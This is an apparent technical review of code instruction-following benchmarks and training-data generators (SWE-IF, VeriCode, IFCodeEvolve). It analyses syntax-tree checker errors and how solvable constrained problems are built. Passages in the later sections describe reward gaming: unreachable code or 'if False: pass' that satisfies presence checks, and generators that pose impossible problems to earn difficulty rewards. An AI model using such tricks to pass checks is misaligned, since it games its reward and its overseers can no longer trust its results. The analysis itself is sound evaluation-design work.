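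How often models follow a constraint also depends on its position. On BigCodeBench in a single turn, models met the first of five constraints 76.0% of the time on average, the third 72.3% and the fifth 73.8%. Over several turns, they did better on the most recent constraint, meeting the fifth 78.9% of the time and the first 74.7%. Zhong and colleagues compare the dip in the middle to "lost in the middle", a known weakness of models on very long inputs, and note that their prompts are only a few hundred tokens long. The dip is less clear on LiveCodeBench, but models still do better on the first constraint in a single turn and on the last over several turns.

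In the multi-turn setting, at least part of the effect comes from later edits undoing earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku met the first constraint 80% of the time right after receiving it, but only 61% of the time after four more revisions. GPT-5's rate barely changed, going from 85% to 86%.

### Do people prefer models that follow constraints?

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, a number that rises when the model wins. Zhong and colleagues took the ratings for coding in September 2025, which rest on more than 800,000 votes, and compared them with a mixture of two scores:

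$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{IF} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{Func}$$

Here IF is the pass rate with one constraint in a single turn, Func is the share of the original problems solved, and $\alpha$ is the weight on following constraints. Among values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the weight that gave the highest correlation with the ratings on BigCodeBench was 0.4 for Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and 0.7 for Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking of the models. The best weights on LiveCodeBench were similar.

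The best mixture could not do worse than either score alone on the data used to choose it, because weights of 0 and 1 were among the options. Zhong and colleagues report that it won by a clear margin, which is better evidence than the win alone, but they compared only about 30 models and didn't test the weights on new ones.

The weights are also easy to misread because their effect depends on how much each score varies across models. On BigCodeBench, functional scores range from 38% to 53%, and scores for following one constraint range from 65% to 89%. Since the second range is wider, a weight of 0.4 gives the two scores roughly equal influence. On LiveCodeBench, functional scores range from 22% to 85%, so the same weight would make correctness count for far more.

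On its own, following constraints predicted the ranking better than correctness did on BigCodeBench, by more than 0.1 in Spearman correlation, but correctness was the better predictor on LiveCodeBench. *SWE-IF* calls instruction following "the primary differentiator among LLMs" in its abstract, which is too broad given the LiveCodeBench result. The preprint's abstract had limited the claim to real-world programming tasks.

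I think this correlation shows at most that models that follow VeriCode's constraints also tend to write code people like, not that people like the code because it follows the constraints. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, which would produce a correlation even if voters never noticed whether the code followed the constraints. Voters on LMArena also write their own prompts, and presumably few of those set a limit on branches. There are also clear exceptions, such as Grok 4, which beat GPT-5 on both BigCodeBench scores but was rated 27 points lower.

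A more direct test would be to train a model to follow the constraints better while keeping its functional score the same, then ask people to compare its code with the original model's without telling them which is which. Zhong and colleagues recommend using instruction following in training as well as evaluation, but they didn't train a model on VeriCode's verdicts.

The published scores give some idea of how well such training might work. If a model met all five constraints on 23.5% of its attempts at every problem, all eight attempts in a GRPO group would pass or all would fail only about 12% of the time, so even an all-or-nothing reward would usually produce the different rewards within a group that GRPO learns from. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would make uniform groups more common. The error-handling constraints would contribute very little, because leading models already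 pass them nearly every time.

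## How a syntax-tree checker decides, and where it errs (April 2026)

Since no linter has a rule that requires a variable called `best`, Huang and colleagues wrote their own checkers. Each of the 27 templates in their starting library comes with a function that reads the syntax tree. They print two in full, one that tests whether a variable exists and one that counts `if` statements. Both are a few lines long and can give wrong results on ordinary Python code.

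A checker gives a false pass when it accepts code that breaks the constraint as a reader would understand it, and a false fail when it rejects code that meets the constraint. The errors below were found by comparing the checkers' printed code with Python's documentation by hand, and Huang and colleagues don't discuss them. This comparison shows how the checkers would treat certain programs, but not how often models write them.

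### Does the code define the variable?

The variable checker receives the code, a name and a mode, which is either "should" or "should not". This is its logic in condensed form:

```python
def defines(code, name):
    found = set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Assign):
            found |= {t.id for t in node.targets if isinstance(t, ast.Name)}
        elif isinstance(node, ast.AnnAssign):
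            if isinstance(node.target, ast.Name):
                found.add(node.target.id)
    return name in found
```

`ast.parse` builds the tree, and `ast.walk` visits every node. At each plain assignment (`Assign`) or assignment with a type annotation (`AnnAssign`), such as `x: int = 1`, the function collects any target that is a simple name. It ignores every other kind of node. In "should" mode the code passes if the name is in the collected set, and in "should not" mode it passes if the name is absent.

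This works for a function that begins with `best = a`. But Python has many other ways to bind a name, which means making it refer to a value, and Python's *Execution model* lists them. Here is how the printed checker handles the main ones:

| Code | Where the tree holds the name | Does the checker collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| `index = 0` | target of an `Assign` | yes |
| `index: int = 0` | target of an `AnnAssign` | yes |
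| `index: int` | target of an `AnnAssign` with no value | yes, though it assigns nothing |
| `index, value = pair` | inside a `Tuple`, which is the target | no |
| `for index in range(n):` | target of a `For` | no |
| `with open(path) as index:` | inside a `withitem` | no |
| `if (index := find(x)) > 0:` | target of a `NamedExpr` | no |
| `except ValueError as index:` | a string in an `ExceptHandler` | no |
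| `case [index, *rest]:` | a string in a `MatchAs` | no |
| `def f(index):` | a string in an `arg` | no |

(The `:=` in the seventh row is the walrus operator, which assigns a value in the middle of an expression.)

The loop is probably the most important omission. Take this function:

```python
def total(values):
    result = 0
    for index in range(len(values)):
        result += values[index]
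    return result
```

The checker collects only `result`, so the function gets a false fail if the user required a variable named `index` and a false pass if the user banned that name. Every "no" in the table produces both errors in the same way.

One published example, which asks whether a list can be rearranged into a palindrome, has eight constraints, including a ban on defining a variable named "index". Python programmers often use that name in a loop such as `for index, value in enumerate(values)`, which the checker misses because the names are in a tuple inside a `For` node. The error may matter little in this problem because it also requires a `while` loop, and code that counts through a list in a `while` loop usually starts with `index = 0`, which the checker catches.

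Whether a checker should count a function parameter as a variable may depend on whether the instruction requires or bans the name. In Python, a parameter is a bound name like any other, but someone who asks for code that defines a variable `best` may not be satisfied with a function that receives `best` from its caller. Someone who bans the name would probably object to a parameter with that name too.

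The printed checker also errs in the other direction, by accepting the bare annotation `index: int`. *PEP 526* (Gonzalez, House and colleagues, 2016), the proposal that added this syntax to Python, explains that it leaves the variable uninitialised, so code that then tries to print it crashes. A function containing only `best: int` and `return max(a, b)` would satisfy the checker's requirement for `best`.

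Such lines can have a legitimate use. Python doesn't allow an annotation in the header of a `for` loop, so a programmer who wants one has to write `index: int` on an earlier line. Another template in the library requires annotations on every variable, and code that follows it may well contain such lines. The printed checker then gets the loop variable right by luck.

### How many `if` statements are there?

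The condition checker makes a list of all the `If` nodes, takes its length and compares it with a target number. The comparison can be "exactly", "at least" or "at most". This is simple enough that the only thing to argue about is what an `If` node is. Consider a function that returns the sign of a number:

```python
def sign(n):
    if n > 0:
        return 1
    elif n < 0:
        return -1
    else:
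        return 0
```

The tree has no separate node type for `elif`. According to the Python documentation, each `elif` appears as an extra `If` node inside the `else` part of the previous `If` node. This function therefore has two `If` nodes, though a reader might well see one `if` statement with three branches. It fails a request for exactly one `if`-`else` statement, and it would also fail "at most one" and pass "at least two".

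The same logic fits on one line:

```python
def sign(n):
    return 1 if n > 0 else -1 if n < 0 else 0
```

This version has no `If` nodes, because a conditional expression produces an `IfExp` node instead. A function could contain fifty conditional expressions and still satisfy a limit of one `if`. A `match` statement can also replace an `if`. One of the published solutions uses a `case` with a condition attached to test whether a number is in a set, which most people would write as an `if`.

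Huang and colleagues also describe the checker differently in their text, where they write that it counts both `ast.If` and `ast.Compare` nodes. A `Compare` node represents a comparison such as `n > 0`. The printed code doesn't count these. The difference is large, and linter rule PLR0912, which VeriCode uses for its own limit on branches, gives a third set of numbers. According to Astral, that rule counts `if`, `elif` and `else` as a branch each, and a chain of twelve conditions and an `else` in its documentation comes to 13. Applying the three definitions by hand gives these totals:

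| Version of `sign` | Printed code | Description in the text | PLR0912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if`, `elif` and `else` | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Two separate `if` statements, then `return 0` | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional expressions | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| `return (n > 0) - (n < 0)` | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last version works because Python treats true as 1 and false as 0 in arithmetic. It contains none of the decisions that a branch limit is meant to restrict, but its total would still be 2 under the description in the text.

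The first version therefore has one, two, three or four conditionals, depending on how they are counted. With a limit of two branches, the lowest value that *SWE IF* recommends, the first version would fail and the other three would pass, though all four functions return the same values.

The printed code is more likely to be what Huang and colleagues ran. If comparisons counted too, a function with a single `if b > best` would have a total of 2 and fail a request for exactly one conditional. Comparisons unrelated to `if` would also count. One published solution, which tests whether a number is abundant (smaller than the sum of its proper divisors), has two `if` statements and five comparisons, so its total would be 7. One of those comparisons is in the header of a `while` loop, one in a list comprehension and one in the final `return`. Equivalent conditions could also get different totals,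 because `0 < n < 10` is one `Compare` node while `0 < n and n < 10` contains two.

The template's wording is also ambiguous. It asks for a number of "if-else" statements, but the checker counts an `if` with no `else` too. A user who meant the wording literally would see a false pass, though I suspect most users don't mean it that way.

A checker can count whole chains instead of `If` nodes by leaving out each `elif`, but it has to distinguish an `elif` from an `if` nested in an `else`, which gives a tree of the same shape. The two differ only in the column numbers that the parser attaches to each node. An `elif` starts in the same column as its `if`, while a nested `if` starts further to the right.

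Linter counts can also change between versions. A user reported on GitHub that version 0.4.4 of Ruff, the linter behind PLR0912, flagged a piece of code for having too many branches but not the equivalent code written with `match` and `case`. The rule's current description includes both keywords. Whether `try` counts is not entirely clear, since one of the description's examples reaches the stated 13 branches only if `try` counts as well as `except`. Anyone who reports a score based on such a rule should therefore state the linter version.

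### Is a list comprehension a `for` loop?

Huang and colleagues prompt a language model to add constraints to a problem and warn it against contradictions, giving the example of requiring exactly one list comprehension while banning `for` loops. But the published problem about abundant numbers requires a list comprehension and bans `for` loops, and its solution sums the divisors with `sum([d for d in divisors if d != n])`.

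The tree shows how both can be true. Here are a loop and a comprehension over the same set:

```
for d in divisors: ...            [d for d in divisors]

For                               ListComp
├─ target: Name d (Store)         ├─ elt: Name d (Load)
├─ iter:   Name divisors (Load)   └─ comprehension
└─ body:   ...                       ├─ target: Name d (Store)
                                     └─ iter:   Name divisors (Load)
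```

A `for` loop is a `For` node, and a list comprehension is a `ListComp` node containing a `comprehension` node. Code that looks for `For` nodes therefore finds none in a list comprehension, even though its source contains the keyword `for`. Huang and colleagues don't print their checker for banned loops, but it must work roughly like this, because they keep a problem only if its solution passes all the checkers.

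Whether this counts as a false pass depends on why the user banned `for` loops. A teacher who wants students to practise recursion would probably see the comprehension as a way around the rule, while a reviewer who finds explicit loops verbose would prefer it. No change to the checker can satisfy both, but users can word the constraint more precisely. "No `for` statements, though comprehensions are fine" and "exactly one `if` statement, counting each `elif` as another" each have only one reading, and a program can check them exactly. Such wording is a bit pedantic, but a model that breaks a vaguely worded constraint may have read it in another reasonable way.

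### The rest of the library

The 27 templates fall into five categories. The last column gives a case that each category's checkers must handle. These cases are inferred from the templates and the published solutions, because only two of the checkers have been published.

| Category | Templates | What they ask for | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and data structures | 9 | a variable with a given name or starting value; names with a given style, length, prefix or suffix; no intermediate variables; a given data structure | `{1, 2}` is a `Set` node, but `set()` is a function call |
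| Logic and control flow | 5 | a number of loops or conditionals; no loops of one kind; a `match` statement; recursion | two functions that call each other |
| Interfaces and types | 4 | a class or function with a given name; a number of parameters; type annotations | `*args`, which accepts any number of arguments |
| Libraries and tools | 6 | a library imported or avoided; built-in functions required or banned; features such as lambda functions | a banned function under another name |
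| Style | 3 | a number of comment lines; comments in English or Chinese; a number of lines of code | none of these are in the tree |

The ban on built-in functions is a good example of how fixing one error can cause another. One published problem forbids `max`, and its solution uses variables called `max_name` and `max_total`, so a plain text search for "max" would produce a false fail. A checker that looks for calls to `max` accepts that solution. It also accepts this code, which most people would say breaks the rule:

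```python
biggest = max
return biggest(values)
```

The obvious fix is to reject any use of the name `max`, whether or not it is a call. But beginners often write their own search for the largest value and call the running result `max`:

```python
max = values[0]
for v in values:
    if v > max:
        max = v
```

This code never uses the built-in function, and the stricter checker would reject it. To get all of these right, a checker has to use Python's scoping rules to work out what each `max` refers to. That is possible in most cases, but it takes much more work than looping over the nodes.

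Required functions raise a similar difficulty. The eight-constraint problem calls for "the built-in 'collections.Counter' function", which is a class in the standard library. Its solution imports `Counter` by name and then uses `Counter(chars)`, so the string `collections.Counter` appears nowhere in the code, and the checker has to connect the import with the call.

Some constraints are easier to meet than they look. A single lowercase word such as `result` is valid in both snake_case, which separates words with underscores, and camelCase, which capitalises each word after the first. Code that uses only such names therefore meets either naming constraint. An unused `import math` also satisfies a requirement to import the library.

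Other constraints can't be met literally. The eight-constraint problem requires type annotations for every function and variable, but two variables inside comprehensions in its own solution have none. Python has no syntax for annotating such variables, so the checker evidently makes an exception that isn't stated in the constraint.

### Comments and line counts

The three style templates need the source text because parsing discards information they check. According to Python's *Lexical analysis*, the syntax ignores comments. Parsing also discards most information about line breaks. For example, `if b > best: best = b` can be written on one line or split after the colon into two, and both versions give the same nodes in the same arrangement, with only the recorded positions changed. Those positions show which lines a statement occupies, but not whether an unoccupied line is blank or holds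 a comment.

Counting lines that contain a `#` would be wrong as well, since the character also appears inside strings. A better way is to use Python's *tokenize* module, which splits source code into its smallest meaningful pieces and returns comments among them:

```python
import io, tokenize

def comment_lines(code):
    tokens = tokenize.generate_tokens(io.StringIO(code).readline)
    return len({t.start[0] for t in tokens if t.type == tokenize.COMMENT})
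```

This function counts a comment at the end of a line of code but not a docstring, and a user might expect the opposite in both cases. "Lines of code" is even vaguer, because it could include blank lines or not. It can be impossible to tell what language a comment is written in when the whole comment is something like `# O(n)`.

Huang and colleagues later have a language model write new checkers, which must be functions that take both the syntax tree and the source text. But their instructions forbid new constraints about comments, line counts or formatting, so the source text is mainly a convenience.

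The prompt for the model under test may also conflict with constraints that require comments. It asks for code "without any explanations, comments, or text outside the code". This most naturally rules out only comments outside the code, but a model that took it as a ban on all comments would fail every one of those constraints.

### Code that doesn't parse

A syntax-tree checker can only check code that parses. If a bracket is missing, `ast.parse` raises an error that the printed functions don't catch, so the program that calls them has to treat it as a pass or a fail. For a constraint such as "define `best`", the natural choice is a fail. For "do not define `index`", a careless programmer might treat the error as "name not found" and let the code pass. Any text with a syntax error would then satisfy every ban.

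The simplest rule is that code that doesn't parse fails all of its constraints. This rule should also apply to constraints on comments and lines, because the behaviour of `tokenize` on invalid code is undefined, according to its documentation. An empty answer needs a separate rule, because it parses into a tree with no statements and would pass any constraint that forbids loops, imports or a variable named `index`.

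The verdict can also depend on the version of Python that runs the checker. Huang and colleagues used Python 3.11, which treats the `type` statement added in version 3.12 as a syntax error. Model-written code that used this statement would fail every constraint, even though it is valid in current versions. Very large or deeply nested code can crash the Python interpreter during parsing, so it is safer to run the checkers in a separate process.

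### Code that never runs

Since `ast.walk` visits every node, it makes no difference to the checker whether the program could ever reach it:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    return max(a, b)
    best = a
```

The last line never runs, but the function passes all the functional tests and the check for `best`. Adding `if False: pass` would provide the one required `if` statement in the same way. This trick works on constraints that require something to be present, including "at least" and "exactly". It doesn't work on bans or on limits such as "at most two loops", because unreachable code can only add nodes to the tree.

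A checker could easily reject code that follows a `return` in the same block or sits under `if False`, but no program can detect every condition that is always false. One of the published solutions is a borderline case. The eight-constraint problem requires a global variable named `palindrome_check_enabled`. The solution sets it to true, then begins the function by returning false if the variable isn't true. That early return never happens unless other code changes the variable. The solution isn't cheating, because the constraint requires only that the variable exist, but it is hard to see what a user would gain from it.

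Unreachable code is a minor issue when a checker is used only to evaluate a model, since few models would write it unprompted, but it may matter more when the checker's verdict is used as a reward.

### How much do these errors matter?

Huang and colleagues compare their checkers with an LLM judge on all 530 problems in their benchmark. On problems with seven or more constraints, the two methods' prompt-level rates differ by no more than six percentage points for 18 of the 19 models. The exception is Seed-OSS-36B, which scores 64% with the checkers and 79% with the judge. The researchers take the overall similarity as evidence that the checkers are accurate.

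Similar averages rule out some kinds of failure, such as a checker that rejects nearly everything. But two methods can have similar averages and still disagree about individual answers, because false passes and false fails cancel out. The instruction-level rates also agree less well for weaker models. On problems with one to three constraints, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite met 45% of them according to the checkers and 61% according to the judge. Part of this gap may come from the instruction to use Python. It heads every list in the published examples, but Huang and colleagues leave it out of their counts. If the judge scored it too, nearly every answer would get one extra "yes". That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge was stricter than the checkers on the same model's answers to longer lists.

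People also reviewed each problem and confirmed that its reference solution meets the constraints. This is a useful test for false passes, but only on one program per problem. It can't reveal false fails, because every reference solution had already passed the checkers. A better test would be to have people label whether a few hundred answers from different models meet each constraint, and to report both kinds of error for each template.

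Even rare checker errors would be worth finding because they add up across constraints. If each checker wrongly rejected 2% of the code that meets its constraint, independently of the others, a perfect model would pass only 87% of problems with seven constraints. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on problems with seven or more constraints, so checker errors at that rate would account for more than half of its apparent failures.

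### A better variable checker

The following version corrects most of the errors in the table above. It is a sketch written for this comparison and is not part of the published library.

```python
import ast

def variables(code, parameters=False):
    tree = ast.parse(code)
    compile(tree, "<answer>", "exec")    # compiles but doesn't run it
    nodes = list(ast.walk(tree))
    skip = {id(n.target) for n in nodes if isinstance(n, ast.AugAssign)
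            or (isinstance(n, ast.AnnAssign) and n.value is None)}
    names = {n.id for n in nodes if isinstance(n, ast.Name)
             and isinstance(n.ctx, ast.Store) and id(n) not in skip}
    names |= {n.name for n in nodes if isinstance(
              n, (ast.ExceptHandler, ast.MatchAs, ast.MatchStar))}
    names |= {n.rest for n in nodes if isinstance(n, ast.MatchMapping)}
    if parameters:
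        names |= {n.arg for n in nodes if isinstance(n, ast.arg)}
    return names - {None}

def check_variable(code, name, wanted=True, parameters=False):
    try:
        found = name in variables(code, parameters)
    except (SyntaxError, ValueError, RecursionError, MemoryError):
        return False
    return found == wanted
```

The main change is that the checker now collects every name that Python's parser marks with `Store`, instead of using a list of the kinds of statement that can assign a value. The parser puts this mark on every `Name` node that receives a value, whether in a loop header, a tuple, a `with` statement or a walrus expression. The checker skips bare annotations and updates such as `x += 1`, which change a variable that must already exist. Names in `except` clauses and `match` patterns need separate code because the tree stores them as plain strings, not `Name` nodes.

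The call to `compile` rejects code that parses but isn't a valid program, without running it. Code rejected here fails the constraint in both modes.

The checker counts parameters only if whoever writes the constraint requests it. It always counts variables inside comprehensions, even though they exist only within the comprehension. It doesn't count imported modules, functions or classes, although Python binds their names too.

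For ordinary code, reading the source is enough to determine which names a function defines. Python has no variable declarations, and it treats a name as local to a block if the block's text binds that name anywhere. But the statement `from settings import *` brings in names that are listed only in another file, and a call such as `exec("best = 1")` runs a string as code, while the tree contains that string only as a constant. A checker could refuse both constructs, which would be reasonable for short exercises but would reject some legitimate programs.

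The improved checker still accepts `best = a` after a `return`. It could record which lines run during the functional tests and count only assignments on those lines. The check would then be dynamic rather than static, and its verdict would depend on how thorough the tests are. An assignment in an error handler, for example, would look unreachable if no test caused the error.

The checker also can't tell whether the variable is useful. A function that sets `best = None` and then returns `max(a, b)` passes, even though the user presumably wanted `best` to hold the larger number. Requiring the code to read the variable later would exclude this example, but a model could still pass by adding a line that reads `best` and does nothing with it. To test what the user meant, the checker would have to follow the value of `best` through the program and compare it with what the function returns. That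 might be feasible for a four-line function, but for longer programs it is easier to ask for something more specific, such as a function that ends with `return best`.

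## Generating constrained problems that are known to be solvable (April 2026)

Training a model on checker verdicts takes thousands of problems, each with constraints that a single program can meet. A language model can write constrained problems quickly, but not all of them will have a solution. Some conflicts are obvious, such as requiring exactly one `while` loop and also banning `while` loops. Others appear only when several constraints are combined. Suppose a solution must have at least two `while` loops, at least two `if` statements and at most four lines, all inside one function. Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three are not. Python requires the function header, each `while` and each `if` to be on separate lines, so a function with two loops and two `if` statements takes at least five lines.

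One precaution is to list conflicts in advance, as *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* did for constraints on ordinary text with a dictionary of combinations to avoid. But a dictionary of conflicting pairs would miss the example above, and with code a conflict can also depend on the task and on the numbers in the constraints.

### Why rewarding difficulty is risky

Problems that the model always solves teach it little, so a generator should look for hard ones. But a generator rewarded only for difficulty may produce impossible problems. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) describe this failure in mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. If a maze designer's reward rises when an agent fails, the designer learns to put the goal where the agent can't reach it. Dennis and colleagues added a second agent and rewarded the designer for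 the difference between the two agents' scores. The designer then gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a simpler rule for programming puzzles. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. Huang and colleagues cite this work among adversarial methods whose generators can easily exploit their reward by posing unsolvable or ill-defined problems. That criticism seems too strong for *Absolute Zero*, which runs each proposed program to get the correct answer, so an answer always exists.

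Solvable problems can still be bad ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent theorems for a second model to prove, and gave no reward for theorems that the second model never proved. Over a long run, the first model drifted towards convoluted statements, more than 80% of which ended in an "either this or that" conclusion. The researchers prevented this with a third model that scored each theorem for clarity and relevance.

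A model can also filter out impossible requests. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an instruction writer when another model failed to follow its instructions, but gave nothing for instructions that a filter model considered contradictory or invalid. The filter agreed with people on about 80% of a 400-example test set. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the filter scored 3.2 points lower on IFEval and 6.0 points lower on CFBench, where it fell below the untrained model. Even an unreliable filter is therefore worth having, but for code, writing a solution and running it avoids relying on a model's opinion.

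### Adding one constraint at a time

Huang and colleagues use this method in IFCodeEvolve, the system that produced their training problems. IFCodeEvolve builds constraints from parametric schemas, each of which has a text template with slots, a range of allowed values for each slot, and a checker that takes the slot values as input. For example, the name-length schema has one slot for "should" or "should not" and one for a number, so a single checker covers "should exceed 5 characters", "should not exceed 12 characters" and every other variant.

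The process starts from 1,565 ordinary Python problems that already have solutions and functional tests. Of these, 958 come from MBPP, a collection of short exercises, 519 from the easy level of the programming site LeetCode, and 88 from ClassEval, which asks for whole classes. IFCodeEvolve then repeats the following steps for each problem:

1. A sampler proposes three schemas that the problem doesn't use yet.
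2. A language model, by default ByteDance's Seed-1.6, discards the incompatible ones and picks the schema that would force the biggest change to the current solution.
3. The same model fills in the slots, preferably with values that the current solution violates. If the solution uses a `for` loop, it might ask for recursion.
4. It rewrites the solution to meet the new constraint as well as all the earlier ones.
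5. The system runs the new solution. The constraint counts only if the solution passes every functional test and every checker so far.

A solution that passes step 5 is called a witness because it proves that the problem can be solved. Huang and colleagues describe the proof as inductive, with each valid step building on the one before, but the last witness is sufficient proof because it passes everything. Going step by step helps mainly because the model can modify a working program instead of satisfying eight constraints from scratch, and a failed attempt loses only one constraint.

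Seed-1.6 isn't trained during this process, so unlike the generators in the previous section's examples of self-play, it can't learn to exploit a reward.

### Choosing the next schema

The sampler in step 1 uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Such a program counts how often each move from a position led to a win, and tries promising moves more often. Here, a position is the sequence of schemas already applied, and a move is the next schema. A win means the model being trained, which Huang and colleagues call the actor, fails the resulting problem.

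The value of schema $\tau$ after the sequence $s$ is

$$Q(s,\tau) = \frac{W(s,\tau) + \alpha P(\tau)}{N(s,\tau) + \alpha} + U(s,\tau)$$

where $N(s,\tau)$ is how many times the sampler has tried the schema at this point, $W(s,\tau)$ is how many of those tries were wins, and $P(\tau)$ is the schema's win rate over all sequences. The smoothing factor $\alpha$ is 10, which has the same effect as adding ten imaginary tries at the schema's overall win rate. This prevents one lucky result from dominating. The second term is an exploration bonus for schemas with few tries:

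$$U(s,\tau) = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } N(s,\tau) = 0 \\ \eta\sqrt{\ln N(s) / N(s,\tau)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the sequence and $\eta$ is 0.5. Take a sequence with 40 visits and two schemas that both have an overall win rate of 0.4:

| | Tried 10 times here, 6 wins | Never tried here |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed win rate | (6 + 4) / (10 + 10) = 0.50 | (0 + 4) / (0 + 10) = 0.40 |
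| Exploration bonus | 0.5 × √(ln 40 / 10) ≈ 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The untried schema gets the higher value, even though the other one has done better than average. But the sampler draws schemas at random with probabilities proportional to $e^Q$ rather than taking the highest values, so the untried schema is only about 10% more likely to come up. If two schemas have equal bonuses, one that always wins is at most 2.7 times as likely to come up as one that never does.

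After 40 visits, a schema tried once gets a bonus of 0.96, almost twice the bonus of an untried one. Tree searches more commonly give untried moves priority.

The tree probably has too little data to matter much beyond the first few constraints. With 27 schemas, there are 702 ordered pairs and 17,550 ordered triples, but each pass over the seeds covers at most 1,565 problems. Most longer sequences will therefore have few or no visits, and for an untried schema the formula reduces to the overall win rate plus 0.5. The value also ignores the task, so a ban on loops gets the same value for sorting a list as for designing a class. The language model has to judge whether the schema suits the task.

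### When to stop

After each new constraint, the actor tries the problem several times. If the share of answers that pass the functional tests and the share that pass every checker are both below a threshold, IFCodeEvolve keeps the problem and stops adding constraints. Otherwise, it adds another constraint.

The threshold is 1, so a problem counts as difficult if at least one answer fails the functional tests and at least one answer, possibly a different one, breaks a constraint. This threshold is easy to meet. If the actor passed the tests 90% of the time and, independently, the checkers 90% of the time, eight attempts would stop the process about a third of the time. A low threshold does have an advantage for GRPO, which learns from problems where some answers do better than others.

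The rule as printed requires both kinds of failure. If the actor's code always works but never meets the constraints, the first average is exactly 1, so the rule classes the problem as too easy and adds more constraints. But instruction-following training should include problems like this.

### Making the library harder

A fixed actor would keep failing at the same things, so Huang and colleagues train it on each batch of new problems and use the improved actor to generate the next batch. They do this for three rounds and change the schema library in two ways between rounds.

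The first is to merge schemas that are harder together. For each ordered pair, the system calculates how often the second schema won when it came directly after the first. If this rate is more than 10 percentage points above the higher of the two schemas' overall win rates, the pair becomes a new schema. For example, if limits on `if` statements and limits on loops win 40% and 45% of the time overall, the second has to win more than 55% of the time when it directly follows the first. Huang and colleagues got a merged schema from these two. Merging lets the sampler impose both requirements at once, but it doesn't create a new kind of requirement.

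The formula has no minimum number of tries, and with 702 pairs to compare, some will pass by luck. For example, if a pair must win more than 60% of its tries to pass, a pair with a true win rate of 50% has a 19% chance of passing after five tries.

The second change replaces the three schemas with the lowest win rates. A language model receives each weak schema, its checker, and several problems that the actor solved despite the schema. The model must write a stricter schema that all of those solutions would fail. Any code that meets the new constraint must also meet the old one, and the model may add only one requirement, which a checker must be able to find in the syntax tree. The model also writes the new checker and two programs that should pass it. The schema enters the library only if it passes a validation check based on these programs.

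In one published case, the old constraint set a naming convention for variables. The stricter version also required a digit in the names, so `result` would fail and `result1` would pass. This meets all the formal conditions, and it was among the ten schemas that the third-round Seed-Coder-8B, an open coding model used as one of the actors, failed most often. But few people would want code written this way. The mutation prompt calls for a requirement that previous solutions happened not to meet, and arbitrary requirements fit that description well. Bailey and colleagues saw the same drift in theorems, although here it comes from the model's instructions rather than its training.

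With Seed-Coder-8B as the actor, the three rounds produced 4,241 problems, or about 1,400 per round. Many have four to nine constraints. One seed can produce several problems because each round starts again from the seeds, and because the system makes two versions of each remaining problem when fewer than 500 are left.

### From three lines to twenty-three

The published palindrome problem shows what eight constraints can do to a simple program. A list can be rearranged into a palindrome if at most one item occurs an odd number of times, so without constraints, a Python programmer might write:

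```python
from collections import Counter
def canPermutePalindrome(s):
    return sum(v % 2 for v in Counter(s).values()) < 2
```

This already meets three of the final constraints, since it uses `Counter`, contains a generator expression (the part inside `sum`) and doesn't define a variable named `index`. The other five require a list comprehension and a `while` loop, a `match` statement, a global variable with a given name, and type annotations throughout, and forbid `sum`. The published witness is 23 lines long, not counting blank lines. Much of it exists only because of the constraints:

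| Part of the witness | Constraint behind it | What it does for the task |
|---|---|---|
| `[c for c in s]` | exactly one list comprehension | copies the input, which `Counter` could have read directly |
| a flag that is always true, and a test of it | a global variable with a given name | nothing |
| a `while True` loop that calls `next` until an error ends it | one `while` loop | the work of an ordinary `for` loop |
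| `match val`, with one case that does nothing | a `match` statement | the work of an `if` |
| a running total | no `sum` | the work of `sum` |

The witness also imports `Iterable` and never uses it. The problem is still valid, and a model that can solve it has shown some skill at satisfying several requirements at once. But a programmer reviewing this code would probably ask to restore the three-line version.

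### What a witness proves

A witness proves that at least one program passes all the functional tests and checkers together, which is a much stronger guarantee than a model's judgment that the constraints look compatible. Other answers don't have to match the witness. *Codoku* (2026) uses witnesses in the same way for puzzles in which a model fills in hidden parts of a program, and the checker accepts any solution that satisfies the puzzle's conditions.

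Seed-1.6 may fail to find a solution even when one exists, so IFCodeEvolve can reject constraints that are possible but hard. The generator's ability therefore limits how difficult the problems can get. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for a general language model, has the same limitation because it drops instruction-following prompts that the teacher model can't answer correctly in four attempts.

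A witness also doesn't show that a checker matches the wording of its constraint. IFCodeEvolve could make such mismatches more common. When the printed variable checker wrongly fails an actor that defines `index` in a `for` loop, the search may record this as a win for the schema. Seed-1.6 only needs to find one program that passes, such as one beginning with `index = 0`. A checker that rejected nearly everything would rarely get a witness, but one that rejects a common way of meeting the constraint could get a high win rate because of its error, and the sampler would then choose it more often. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Comparing the checkers' verdicts with human verdicts on the schemas with the highest win rates would be a good way to find out.

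After the witness has passed, a language model also rephrases each problem's constraints to add variety, and may combine several into one sentence. It is instructed to preserve the logic, but rerunning the witness wouldn't reveal a mistake because the checkers don't use the text. The constraint in the palindrome problem is "exactly one list comprehension and one while loop", which leaves it unclear whether a second `while` loop would be allowed.

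Finally, a witness doesn't show whether the constraints are worth having. Huang and colleagues had people screen their benchmark problems for value. Their rubric includes an example of a bad result, in which the original code selects strings of a given length in one line, while the constrained version counts each string's characters by recursion. With Python's default settings, the recursive version crashes on strings longer than about a thousand characters. Huang and colleagues describe this screening only for the benchmark, so the training problems probably include many such cases.

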